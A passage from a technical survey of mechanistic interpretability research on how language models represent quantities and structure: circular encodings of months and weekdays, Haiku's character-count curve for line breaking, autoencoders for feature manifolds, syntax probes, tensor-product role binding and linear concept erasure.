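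Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the sum through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later blocks turn it into the answer. They conclude that the models use the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step in which GPT-J multiplies the cosines and sines. Without that step, the helix for a + b is not enough to establish the Clock algorithm, because any method of addition that delivers its result in the model's usual number format, including the Pizza algorithm, would also produce one.

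### A circle at the input and a decimal sum in the middle

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. A model that has a circle for months and can add angles could instead rotate August halfway around the circle.

They used distributed alignment search, which one solver of the BlueDot puzzle had also used, to find where the model combines the two inputs. At the last token, they could swap the starting month or the number of months with over 95% success just before the MLP block in layer 18. Just after that block, swapping the starting month worked far less often, and swapping the answer worked almost every time. If the model had rotated a point around the month circle, that circle should appear at the last token around this layer. Using probes,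 they found the circle at the month's own token in every part of the network, but they could not find it reliably at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

Swaps between tasks identified the intermediate result as the sum. Inserting the sum from "6+8=" into a prompt about months made the model answer "February", and inserting the result from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made it answer 14. Swaps into addition prompts produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too large, and never produced a month. Sums of 9 and 21 stayed distinct, although both stand for September. The model had often computed the right sum even when it named the wrong month.

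The sum lies on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, not 12. Feucht and colleagues could steer the answers about months, weekdays and hours with probes trained only on addition, but they had to enlarge the circles tenfold. They traced most of the addition to 28 units in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer. Setting these units to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. When they kept these units and removed all the others in the layer, accuracy was 86%.

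These units come closer to the missing multiplication than anything found in GPT-J. Each unit in Llama's MLP blocks computes two weighted sums, passes one through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by the other. For months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 units compute one sum from the starting point and the other from the number of steps, so each multiplies a function of one input by a function of the other. For plain addition, all 28 compute both sums from both inputs, which makes their contribution harder to interpret.

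The decimal sum is consistent with the edits of Engels and colleagues, who moved the point at the month's or weekday's own token in early layers. This changes which month or day the model reads, and the model can then look up the corresponding number without using the circle to add. The two studies also used different versions of Llama, and Feucht and colleagues tested only one model, so other models may well add by rotating around the circle.

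Feucht and colleagues point to work that traces such circles to the statistics of the training text, which could explain why a model has a circle that it doesn't use for arithmetic. Suppose that the similarity between two months' contexts depends only on how far apart they are in the year, and falls off smoothly with distance. The leading principal components of the twelve months are then a cosine and a sine, and plotting one against the other gives a circle.

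### Ring or spokes

If the angle on the circle of days is a continuous variable, points between the days should also represent times, such as a time between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in a late layer of Mistral, where "very early on Monday" shifted the activation toward Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifted it toward Tuesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that distances along a curve fitted through the activations match distances between the model's output distributions. On this view, steering a model means moving its activations along such a curve instead of pushing them in a fixed direction.

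Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, directly tested the gaps between days on the ring. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days in Llama-3.1-8B and measured how strongly a small change at layer 2 affects layer 28. Sensitivity was low around each day and high between days, so moving around the ring at constant speed changed the output in steps. The regions of low sensitivity also extended inward and outward from each day, like seven spokes.

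Steering at layer 28, as in the earlier study, gave a much smoother change. Few layers remain after layer 28 to pull an activation toward one day or another, so the smooth change doesn't establish that the model works with intermediate days.

Gupta and colleagues looked for the time of day using sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 different hours. The main direction for clock time was at 88 degrees to the weekday plane, and 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane. The hour shifted the angle within the plane as Engels and colleagues had seen, but by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

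They then steered the weekday in prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and recorded the hour that the model predicted. Moving halfway to the next or previous day along the circle changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An edit of the same size along the direction from early to late, with the part inside the circle's plane removed, changed it by 1.8 hours one way and 1.1 hours the other. Llama therefore has a usable direction for the time of day that is distinct from the angle on the weekday circle.

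The gaps between days might also have represented uncertainty between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the wording became more balanced, activations moved from one day's position toward the center of the ring, rather than around the ring toward the other day. At an even split, their average distance from the center was 21 to 27% smaller than when the sentence gave one day as certain. Because the less certain points lie inside the ring of certain ones, reading this uncertainty from the plane for all seven days at once would require measuring distance, as reading country does in BlueDot's network. Gupta and colleagues did not test whether the model uses that distance, and other directions may carry the same information linearly.

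In tens of thousands of excerpts of ordinary web text ending in a weekday, activations for the same day were scattered widely enough that they seemed to fill the gaps between days. Much of that scatter came from the preceding words, which moved the activations for all seven days together. When Gupta and colleagues put each of the seven days at the end of the same excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven activations, the points fell into seven separate clusters.

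The sensitivity results are the weakest evidence. Some of the pattern comes from the model's scores for the weekday names, although a weaker version remained after Gupta and colleagues excluded those names. Low sensitivity also may not reliably identify the activations that a model normally produces. The experiments on clock time and web text don't assume that it does. They suggest that seven linear probes recover the day as well as an angle would, since the positions between days don't seem to carry more information about it. But weekdays are an easy case for spokes because there are only seven. Gupta and colleagues did not test features that vary continuously, such as color.

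## Counting characters along a curve

The number of characters on a line of text takes many more values than the seven weekdays, which fit easily around one circle. To format text, a language model has to distinguish these values and subtract one from another. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this when it predicts where a line must break. Haiku stores the count on a curve in about six dimensions and reads it by multiplying projections of one token's activation vector by projections of another's.

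### The task

Old emails, source code and scanned documents often have lines of limited width. Suppose the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum", which takes ten characters with its space and period. Only eight remain, so the line must break, though a shorter word such as "tin" would have fit.

None of these numbers are in the input. Tokens differ in length, and the model has to infer the limit from the lines above. Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from prose passages and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

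### Why a curve

When Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's activation vectors for each of the 150 character counts, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six principal components to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe can still read the count, even though the averages don't lie along one direction, because some weighted sum of the coordinates rises steadily along the curve. After Haiku's second layer, the probe explains 98.5% of the variance in the count, which would mean a typical error of about 5 characters if the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150. A classifier with a separate linear score for each count also had an error of about 5 characters, so these results are not evidence that the curve makes the count easier for a researcher to read.

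The curve may still help the model keep counts distinct. Layer normalization limits the length of an activation vector, so a model can't separate 150 values by making a line ever longer. If the values were evenly spaced on a line from −1 to +1, neighbors would be 0.013 apart. Suppose instead that each count n has a position on three circles, at angle 2πn/150 on the first, twice that on the second and three times that on the third, with the result scaled so that every vector has length 1. Neighbors are then 0.090 apart, nearly seven times as far, using six dimensions. A real count needs an open curve, because 1 and 150 should not be neighbors. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would separate them further but take 150 dimensions.

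In exchange, counts that are far apart interfere with each other. On the three circles, the dot product of two counts depends only on their difference d:

s(d) = ⅓(cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ), with θ = 2πd/150.

The similarity falls from 1 at d = 0 to −0.44 at d = 31, then rises to 0 at d = 50. The similarities between Haiku's counts rebound in the same way, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. They show that ringing appears whenever many points that should be similar only to their neighbors are placed in a few dimensions. Circles like these are a fair model of the real curve, since they explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components.

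### How the count builds up

Each token's input vector encodes the token's length, and attention heads in the first two layers add the lengths up. A head assigns a weight to each token it can attend to, with the weights summing to 1. It then applies a linear function to each token's vector and outputs the weighted sum of the results. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.05 to each token since the last line break and the remaining weight to the line break. If each token contributes its length and the line break contributes zero, the output is 0.05 times the character count. This works for up to 20 tokens, because 20 tokens use all the available weight.

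Haiku's heads are cruder, and each specializes in a different part of the line. One head in the first layer attends to the line break for about four tokens, while its output favors counts from 5 to 20. Once it stops attending to the line break, the line must contain about eight tokens of roughly five characters each, so the output favors a count of 40. The head then lowers this estimate if the recent tokens are short and raises it if they are long. Five such heads explain 93% of the variance in the count, and eleven heads across both layers explain 97%.

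The output of each first-layer head moves along a nearly straight line, but different heads' outputs move most at different points in the text line. If one head's output grows over the first 20 characters and another's over the next 20, their sum moves first in one head's direction and then in the other's. The second-layer heads take this bent path as input and bend it further.

### Attention multiplies projections

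To find out how much room remains, the model has to compare the count at the current token with the line width, which Haiku stores at the line-break tokens. Attention compares two tokens through a product. A head multiplies the current token's activation vector h by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and an earlier token's vector h′ by a matrix W_K to get a key. Its score for the pair is

(W_Q h)·(W_K h′) = (q₁·h)(k₁·h′) + (q₂·h)(k₂·h′) + …,

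where the q's and k's are the rows of the two matrices. A quadratic probe multiplies projections of a single activation vector, while attention multiplies a projection of one token's vector by a projection of another's. The head then converts its scores into attention weights.

A score of this kind can't detect the end of a line if the count c and the width w each lie along a straight line. The score would have the form (αc + β)(γw + δ), which for a given width only rises or only falls as c grows. It could not peak just before c reaches w. On a circle it can. If W_Q rotates the count's point forward by s characters, the score is

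cos a · cos b + sin a · sin b = cos(a − b), with a = 2π(c + s)/150 and b = 2πw/150.

The score is highest when exactly s characters remain (w − c = s), whatever the width. Rotation is a linear map, so a matrix can perform it. Three circles give a sharper peak than one, with the score falling to half its maximum 12 characters from the peak instead of 25.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Haiku that work this way. Before multiplication by the head's W_Q and W_K matrices, the probe directions for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, highest where the two numbers are equal. After multiplication, the similarity reaches nearly 1 and peaks where the width is slightly larger than the count. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. A random head in the same layer produced almost no such pattern.

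One head isn't enough to determine the number of characters remaining, because its output rises and then falls as the end of the line of text approaches. One head in Haiku, for example, gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining. Haiku combines about three heads with different offsets. One head's output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, another's when 10 to 20 remain, and the third's when 5 to 15 remain. Each output stays close to a straight line, but their sum follows a curve in two dimensions on which all the counts are well separated.

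The final decision about whether to break the line is linear. Late in the network, the representations of the number of characters remaining, r, and the length of the next word, ℓ, lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces and curve only moderately. If u·h is close to r and v·h is close to ℓ, then (u − v)·h is close to r − ℓ, and the word fits when this is at least zero. For "aluminum", r − ℓ is 8 − 10 = −2, so the word doesn't fit. A flat boundary fitted to average activations predicted real line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91. Some errors occur because Haiku predicts the wrong next word. The account also doesn't explain how Haiku handles words made of several tokens.

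### Testing the mechanism

Gurnee and colleagues removed the subspace encoding the character count at one early layer, and the model's loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. They then edited the "aluminum" example by subtracting the average activation for a count of 42 and adding the average for another count. Making this change within the six dimensions was enough to control whether Haiku broke the line. A similar edit to the two-dimensional curve for characters remaining also worked.

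They also used the mechanism to predict a mistake. In records of changes to code, the string "@@" marks a place from which a model may need to start counting, and some of the counting heads attend to it. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose shifted these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the line-break prediction. Of 180 two-character strings, most reduced the probability of a line break only moderately from 0.79. The few that reduced it a lot were mostly code symbols, and strings that shifted more attention away tended to have larger effects.

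T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in open models, using text with lines of 150 characters.

| Model | Variance in the count explained by a linear probe | Variance of the average vectors in three components | Line breaks predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 87% | 94% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 95% | 63% |
| Pythia-410M | 72% | 97% | 64% |
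| Pythia-160M | 74% | 95% | 36% |
| GPT-2 | 36% | 79% | 12–20%, depending on size |

The two Pythia models encode the count about equally well, but the smaller one predicts far fewer line breaks, so encoding the count is not enough for the task. The shape of the curve in these plots is weak evidence by itself. In the three strongest models that T-Tech measured, the curve turns once about every 155 characters, which is nearly the line width in the test. As with the months, principal components of smoothly changing averages tend to look like sines and cosines, so the single turn may reflect the range of the test more than the model.

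Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* that in Llama-3.1-8B, removing three dimensions that contain the curve made line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random dimensions had no effect. They then fine-tuned the model to bring its activations closer to an ideal helix, without training it on the correct line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary fine-tuning. But inserting the improved helix into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9, so most of the gain must have come from changes outside those three dimensions. Month arithmetic showed the same pattern. Training on the circles raised accuracy from 36% to 73%, but inserting the improved circles into the original model raised it only to 37%.

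Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, like Claude, matches two curves to track length, and it does so in tasks other than line breaking. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked the model to write sentences with a given number of words. Three heads in one layer responded to the approaching end, each over a different range. The same heads were active when the prompt contained random strings of equal length and the model had to infer the length of the next string. Their queries encode the current position on one curve and their keys encode the target length on another, and the two line up where position equals target. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at the ends of the earlier strings with those from a prompt with shorter strings, the model ended the new string at about the shorter length.

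### Curves in sparse autoencoders

Gurnee and colleagues first trained probes for quantities they guessed the model might use, but made little progress. They had not yet separated the count from the line width, and they did not expect Haiku to store the width only at line breaks. A relative of the sparse autoencoder, with ten million latents, led to the breakthrough. Ten of its latents respond to the character count, each over its own range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. For most counts, two latents are active and their relative strengths give a position between them, so the ten together trace the curve with slight kinks. The latents' roles became clear only on text with known line widths. T-Tech likewise found that automatically written descriptions of such latents often miss their connection to position.

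An autoencoder could in principle describe a curve with a small, fixed group of latents whose directions span the curve's subspace. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested five autoencoder designs on Llama-3.1-8B and found that none did this. Reconstructing features such as years, colors and temperatures took many more latents than their subspaces have dimensions, and the latents covered overlapping stretches of each curve. For years, some latents responded to the decade, while others responded to the last digit and so became active once every ten years.

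The latents for one curve therefore have to be grouped after training. Engels and colleagues had grouped them by the cosine similarity of their directions, but latents that cover distant parts of a curve, or that span its subspace at right angles, need not be similar. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which latents are active together. They set sᵢ to +1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't, and fitted

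p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ bᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents and bᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. A positive Jᵢⱼ means that two latents tend to occur together once the others are taken into account, and a negative one means that they tend to exclude each other. Strong values of either sign suggest that they belong to the same curve. On nine latents from three known features, this method separated the groups clearly and cosine similarity did not. Applied without labels, it recovered groups for temperature, color and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues consider it a workaround, because many latents respond to more than one thing and blur the groups.

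Curves may also use up an autoencoder's capacity. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) suppose that the n-th latent assigned to a curve reduces the loss in proportion to n^−(1+β), while a latent for the n-th most common ordinary feature reduces it in proportion to n^−(1+α). If β is smaller than α, the benefit of dividing the curve more finely shrinks more slowly than the benefit of representing rarer features, so most new latents eventually go to the curve. In one simulation, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

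Whether this happens in practice is unknown. When Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial curves whose points also varied in distance from the center, extra latents soon stopped helping. In Haiku, dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count into very similar ranges, which suggests that the number of latents used for this curve, at least, does not grow without limit.

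### Products in place of thresholds

A bilinear autoencoder has latents that are nonlinear from the start. In the version of Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, each latent is a product of two projections,

fⱼ = (lⱼ·h)(rⱼ·h),

and the decoder reconstructs the products of all pairs of activations instead of the activations themselves. With 1,024 activations there are about a million such products, but training never has to list them. The reconstruction error depends only on the latents' values, the length of h and the overlaps between latents, and the overlap of latents i and j is simply (lᵢ·lⱼ)(rᵢ·rⱼ).

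To find curves, Dooms and Gauderis combined latents that interact strongly, took the main eigenvectors of the combination and plotted activations along them. They visually inspected about 50 combinations from a small Qwen model, and roughly half had some nonlinear structure, such as an off-center circle for the first digits of a year. Autoencoders trained from different starting points were over 99% similar in their overall reconstruction, which is much more stable than sparse autoencoders usually are. This figure doesn't measure the similarity of individual latents.

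Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, build each latent from squares:

z = c₁(w₁·h)² + c₂(w₂·h)² + …

A weighted sum of squared projections gives the latent a curved boundary, as in the quadratic probe for BlueDot's network, whereas an ordinary latent, ReLU(w·h), has a flat one. Letting latents combine several squares lowered the reconstruction error on language models. Autoencoders with different constraints learned the same subspaces but different individual latents.

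Dooms and colleagues also prove that a squared latent is far more selective than a linear one in high dimensions, but the comparison is uneven because both latents have the same threshold. The proof compares how often (w·h)² and w·h exceed τ, for vectors of length 1. With τ = 0.5, the projection has to exceed 0.71 in size to activate the squared latent but only 0.5 to activate the linear one. If the linear latent also required a projection above 0.71, the squared latent would be active twice as often as the linear one, because it also responds to negative projections.

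A quadratic latent can reveal the plane that contains a circle without giving a point's position on the circle. If c₁ and c₂ are equal and the two directions are perpendicular, z is the squared distance from the center, which is the same for every weekday. A researcher still has to plot the points and work out what varies along the curve. Finding out whether the model uses that information would take causal tests, which Dooms and Gauderis left to future work.

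These autoencoders also describe one activation vector at a time, so they can't by themselves reveal a comparison between two tokens. In Haiku, the curves for count and width line up only after a head applies W_Q to one token and W_K to another, which Gurnee and colleagues found by examining the weights of particular heads. Researchers who have identified such heads can use them to search unlabeled text. Dunefsky and colleagues ran probes on the output of their three heads over ordinary text. They found the same countdown where the model formats tables made of text characters and where it predicts the end of a tweet quoted in a news article.

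## Sentence trees and grammatical roles

Haiku's attention heads compare a character count at one token with a line width at another. Grammatical relations also connect tokens, and researchers read them from pairs of activation vectors in a similar way. Linguists often describe a sentence as a tree that links each word, except the root, to the word it depends on. In "cats chase dogs", both nouns depend on the verb. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "cats" and "dogs" are each one link from "chase" and two links from each other.

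### Squared distance

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for these distances in language models. Their structural probe takes the activation vectors of two words, hᵢ and hⱼ, projects them into a subspace with a learned matrix B, and computes

d² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖².

Training adjusts B until d² is as close as possible to the tree distance for all pairs of words in a collection of annotated sentences.

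Suppose the vectors are (1, 0, 3) for "cats", (0, 0, 0) for "chase" and (0, 1, 3) for "dogs", where the third number marks nouns. The squared distance is 2 between the two nouns and 10 between each noun and the verb. If B keeps only the first two numbers, the squared distance between the nouns is still 2, but the squared distance between each noun and the verb falls to 1. These match the distances in the tree. To rebuild the tree, the probe links the closest pairs first and skips any link that would close a loop.

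Without squaring, the distance between the nouns would be 1.41 instead of 2. Squaring works because of Pythagoras' theorem. If every link in a tree has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others, the squared distance between two words n links apart is n. Unsquared distances can't reproduce even some small trees. If three words depend on the same verb, each pair would have to lie on exactly opposite sides of it, which is impossible.

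Researchers often call this probe linear because B is a linear map, but the readout has degree 2, as Lee and Kondor note. Multiplying out the square gives

‖Bhᵢ‖² + ‖Bhⱼ‖² − 2(Bhᵢ)·(Bhⱼ),

and the last term multiplies projections of one word by projections of the other. Checking whether a subject agrees with its verb also took such a product.

Hewitt and Manning tested BERT and ELMo, an older recurrent language model. A second probe used the squared length ‖Bh‖² to estimate a word's depth in the tree and thus find the root.

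| What the probe receives | Links recovered | Root found |
|---|---|---|
| No activations; each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's input vectors, without context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| Averages of the input vectors, weighted toward nearby words | 51.7% | 54.3% |
| ELMo's input vectors after a random, untrained layer | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 90.1% |

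The untrained layer is the most useful baseline because it mixes in context from the whole sentence. The probe's advantage on ELMo and BERT over this baseline must therefore come from what those models learned. A subspace of 64 to 128 dimensions was enough for the probe.

### A kernel and an angle

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, kept the matrix B but replaced the squared distance with

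2 − 2·exp(−‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² / 2σ²),

where σ is a fixed width. This probe has as many parameters as the original, and it recovered more links in all six languages they tested. The share rose from 58.0 to 62.8% in English and from 48.5 to 57.0% in Tamil. White and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax nonlinearly, and they suggested that the formula helps because it resembles the one for attention weights.

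The formula is a reason to doubt that conclusion. For a given B, the new distance always increases with the original distance, so both rank all pairs of words in the same order. That order is enough to determine the tree, as *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) points out, so a structural probe with the same B would recover exactly the same links. The gain must therefore come from how training chooses B. The likely reason, according to White and colleagues, is that the new distance levels off, so training gives less weight to words that are far apart and more to close ones. In three of the six languages, the correlation with the true distances fell. White and colleagues also tried a polynomial kernel, which can change the order of the distances, but it recovered more links in only two languages and fewer in the other four.

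Distances alone can't distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", because the two trees have the same shape. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) also uses the direction of the difference vector B(hᵢ − hⱼ). Its polar probe learns a typical direction for each type of relation, such as subject or object. The length of the difference vector indicates whether two words are linked, and the best-matching direction gives the type. Swapping the two words reverses the vector, so its sign shows which word depends on the other. In the three-word example, "cats" minus "chase" is (1, 0) and "dogs" minus "chase" is (0, 1). If (1, 0) is the direction for subjects, "cats" is the subject.

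The polar probe distinguished relation types by direction with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.74 for the structural probe and 0.50 for a polar probe on an untrained model. The structural probe was not trained on relation types, so the raw activations are a fairer comparison. They reached 0.80 without any probe, probably because nouns and verbs already form separate clusters. In Llama-2-7B, the polar probe recovered 62.9% of links with the correct type and direction. When type and direction were ignored, it found about as many links as the structural probe.

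Distance and angle can't both be exact. In "big black dogs", both adjectives have the same relation to the noun. If that relation has one direction and one length, the two adjectives have the same position, although they are two steps apart in the tree.

### Whether models use the trees

Some mistakes suggest that the probes rely partly on word order. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested both probes on sentences built for the purpose. When adverbs separated the subject from its verb, a distance of three words lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A noun next to the verb, such as "cat" in "The mouse by the cat moves", also tended to mislead the probes. A word's predictability made little difference.

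When a probe recovers a sentence's syntax incorrectly, the error could come from the model or only from the probe. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared probe results with tests in which a model must prefer a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. How well the probes recovered syntax did not explain how well the models did on these tests.

Interventions give more direct evidence, though it is mixed. *What if This Modified That?* (2021) edited BERT's activation vectors so that a structural probe would read a different tree from them. According to *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022), the original BERT's output changed with the tree, but the output of a version fine-tuned to answer questions did not. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* adds that the effects varied across models and probes. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reviews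 a narrower experiment, in which changing BERT's encoding of whether a word is inside a relative clause changed its predicted verb forms in the way grammar requires. The paper calls such results preliminary evidence that models represent syntax.

*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues, 2026) examined meaning rather than grammar. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B descriptions such as "The pilot follows the teacher. The farmer is helped by the teacher", with the statements in random order. They probed the names in a list at the end, so that the distance between words in the description could not reveal the relations. Across five kinds of description, predicted and true values had rank correlations of about 0.8 for whether a relation existed and 0.5 to 0.7 for its type. The model answered questions better when the probe's errors were smaller,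 and adding a relation's direction to an activation shifted the answer. However, the code seems fragile, because adding two people to descriptions of who does what to whom cut the score for relation type by more than half.

### Binding words to roles

These probes compare the vectors of two words, but a model may also need to store a whole sentence in one vector, for example at the final period. Adding up the word vectors would give "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same code. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed a solution, the tensor-product representation. It has a vector f for each word and a vector r for each role, such as subject or object. Multiplying every entry of f by every entry of r gives a matrix, and the sentence is the sum of these matrices:

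T = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + …

Leave out the verb, and let "cats" be (1, 2), "dogs" (3, 1), the subject role (1, 0) and the object role (1, 1).

| | "Cats" as subject | "Dogs" as object | Sum T |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 1, 0 | 3, 3 | 4, 3 |
| Second row | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 1 |

Retrieving the subject takes a vector u whose dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. Here u = (1, −1), and

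Tu = (4 − 3, 3 − 1) = (1, 2),

which is "cats". For the object, u = (0, 1) gives (3, 1), which is "dogs". Once the role is fixed, u is fixed too, and each number in the answer is a weighted sum of the entries of T. A linear probe can do this.

If the role is also an input, as when a question can ask either who chased or who was chased, u varies too. The first number in the answer is then 4u₁ + 3u₂, where 4 and 3 come from the sentence and u₁ and u₂ come from the question, so the readout has to multiply two inputs. A weighted sum of the inputs can't give the right answer in every case, because the task is an XOR. "Cats" is the answer for the subject of "cats chase dogs" and the object of "dogs chase cats", and "dogs" is the answer in the other two cases.

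Even with a fixed role, linear retrieval requires that no role vector be a linear combination of the others. The onion code of the small recurrent networks fails this condition because it is a tensor-product representation whose role vectors are 1, 0.4 and 0.16 times the same vector. Any u that responds to one position therefore also responds to the others.

### Probes built from role vectors

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested whether ordinary linear probes work by retrieving roles. They assumed that an activation vector has the form

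h = W·vec(T) + b,

where vec(T) lists the entries of T, and fitted the word vectors, the role vectors, W and b to a model's activations. From these they calculated a probe in three steps. It undoes b and W approximately, multiplies the result by the u for one role, and compares the answer with every word's vector. All three steps are linear, so they combine into a single set of probe weights.

They used sentences such as "the linguist will see the student", with 77 occupations and five verbs. They compared the calculated probes with ordinary trained ones on 2,966 sentences that had not been used to produce either kind.

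| Model | Role | Trained probe | Calculated probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | subject | 99.3% | 89.6% |
| ModernBERT | verb | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| ModernBERT | object | 96.5% | 91.5% |
| EmbeddingGemma | subject | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| EmbeddingGemma | verb | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma | object | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3 | subject | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3 | verb | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3 | object | 99.9% | 98.3% |

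Guessing would get 1.3% of nouns right. The calculated probes for subject and object share 77 word vectors and differ only in u, so these models seem to encode a noun in related ways in both roles. The calculated probes still depend on labels, because fitting the word and role vectors required knowing each word's role.

The results for recurrent networks were less clear. In a GRU trained to reverse six-token sequences, a trained linear probe always identified the last token but identified the first only 58.7% of the time. The calculated probe identified the first token 57.3% of the time. Yet when Zhang and McCoy replaced the network's state with its tensor-product approximation, the network still output 99.96% of sequences correctly. The network outputs the first token last, so an onion code would store that token at the smallest scale. Zhang and McCoy noted the similarity to an onion code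 but did not test for one.

A model could have unrelated directions for "linguist as subject" and "linguist as object", and linear probes would work just as well. To rule this out, Zhang and McCoy repeated the fit after removing every sentence that had any of seven chosen nouns as a subject or any of seven others as an object. The approximation explained 95.1% of the variance in the activations on sentences with these missing combinations, compared with 97.3% on other test sentences. If the directions were unrelated, the approximation would have had no basis for predicting the new combinations.

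### Changing a word's role

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models use this structure. The experiment used OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. At every layer, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues replaced the model's activation vectors for the variable parts of the input with tensor-product approximations. Average accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task.

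They then edited single roles. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the contribution of "polite" as an adjective of the object and added its contribution as an adjective of the subject. When the task was to put such sentences into the present tense, the model's output matched the edited version ("The polite economists stop the tourists") in 98% of cases. Across 31 kinds of edit to words and roles, the average success rate was 90.3%. In two of the grammar tasks, edits that followed word order but ignored sentence structure mostly failed, so the roles encode more than position in the text.

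Editing a word's own activation vector was nearly enough to replace that word with another. Changing a grammatical role this way worked much less well, which suggests that GPT-OSS spreads information about structure over the tokens that follow.

McCoy and colleagues had to choose the roles in advance. A good fit does not establish that the model has exactly those roles, since a detailed set can imitate a simpler one. For GPT-OSS, the best set was specific to each task, and each role combined the positions of two tokens. The choice of roles also affects conclusions about trees. In seven language models, McCoy and colleagues approximated the activation at the period after sentences of varied structure. Roles based on a word's position, counted from both ends of the sentence, fitted much better than roles taken from the grammatical tree. The activation at the period therefore seems to store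 mainly word order, even if the tree can be read from the words themselves.

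## What remains after a concept is removed linearly

McCoy and colleagues tested whether a model uses a feature by swapping one grammatical role for another. Researchers can also test this by removing the feature, which is called concept erasure. They change activation vectors so that probes can no longer recover a chosen property, such as the gender of the person a text describes, while preserving as much other information as possible. They also use concept erasure to keep classifiers from relying on gender or race. Many erasure methods protect only against linear probes. Even when no linear probe can recover the property, the vectors can still contain enough information for the network's next layers to make it linearly accessible again.

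### Equal means

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. This covers any loss that is a convex function of the probe's score, such as cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers.

For a yes/no feature, the probe's score is w·h + b. Because the loss is convex, its average over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score, which is w·(class mean) + b. If the two means are equal, this average score is the same for both classes, so a constant guess of that score does at least as well as the probe. For the converse, start from the best constant guess, with w = 0. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to w is then

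−p(1 − p)(μ_yes − μ_no),

where p is the share of "yes" inputs. If the means differ, a small step of w toward μ_yes − μ_no lowers the loss.

LEACE makes the means equal with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations, among all edits that use only a matrix and a shift. For a yes/no feature, its formula reduces to

h′ = h − (v·(h − μ)) δ, with v = Σ⁻¹δ / (δ·Σ⁻¹δ),

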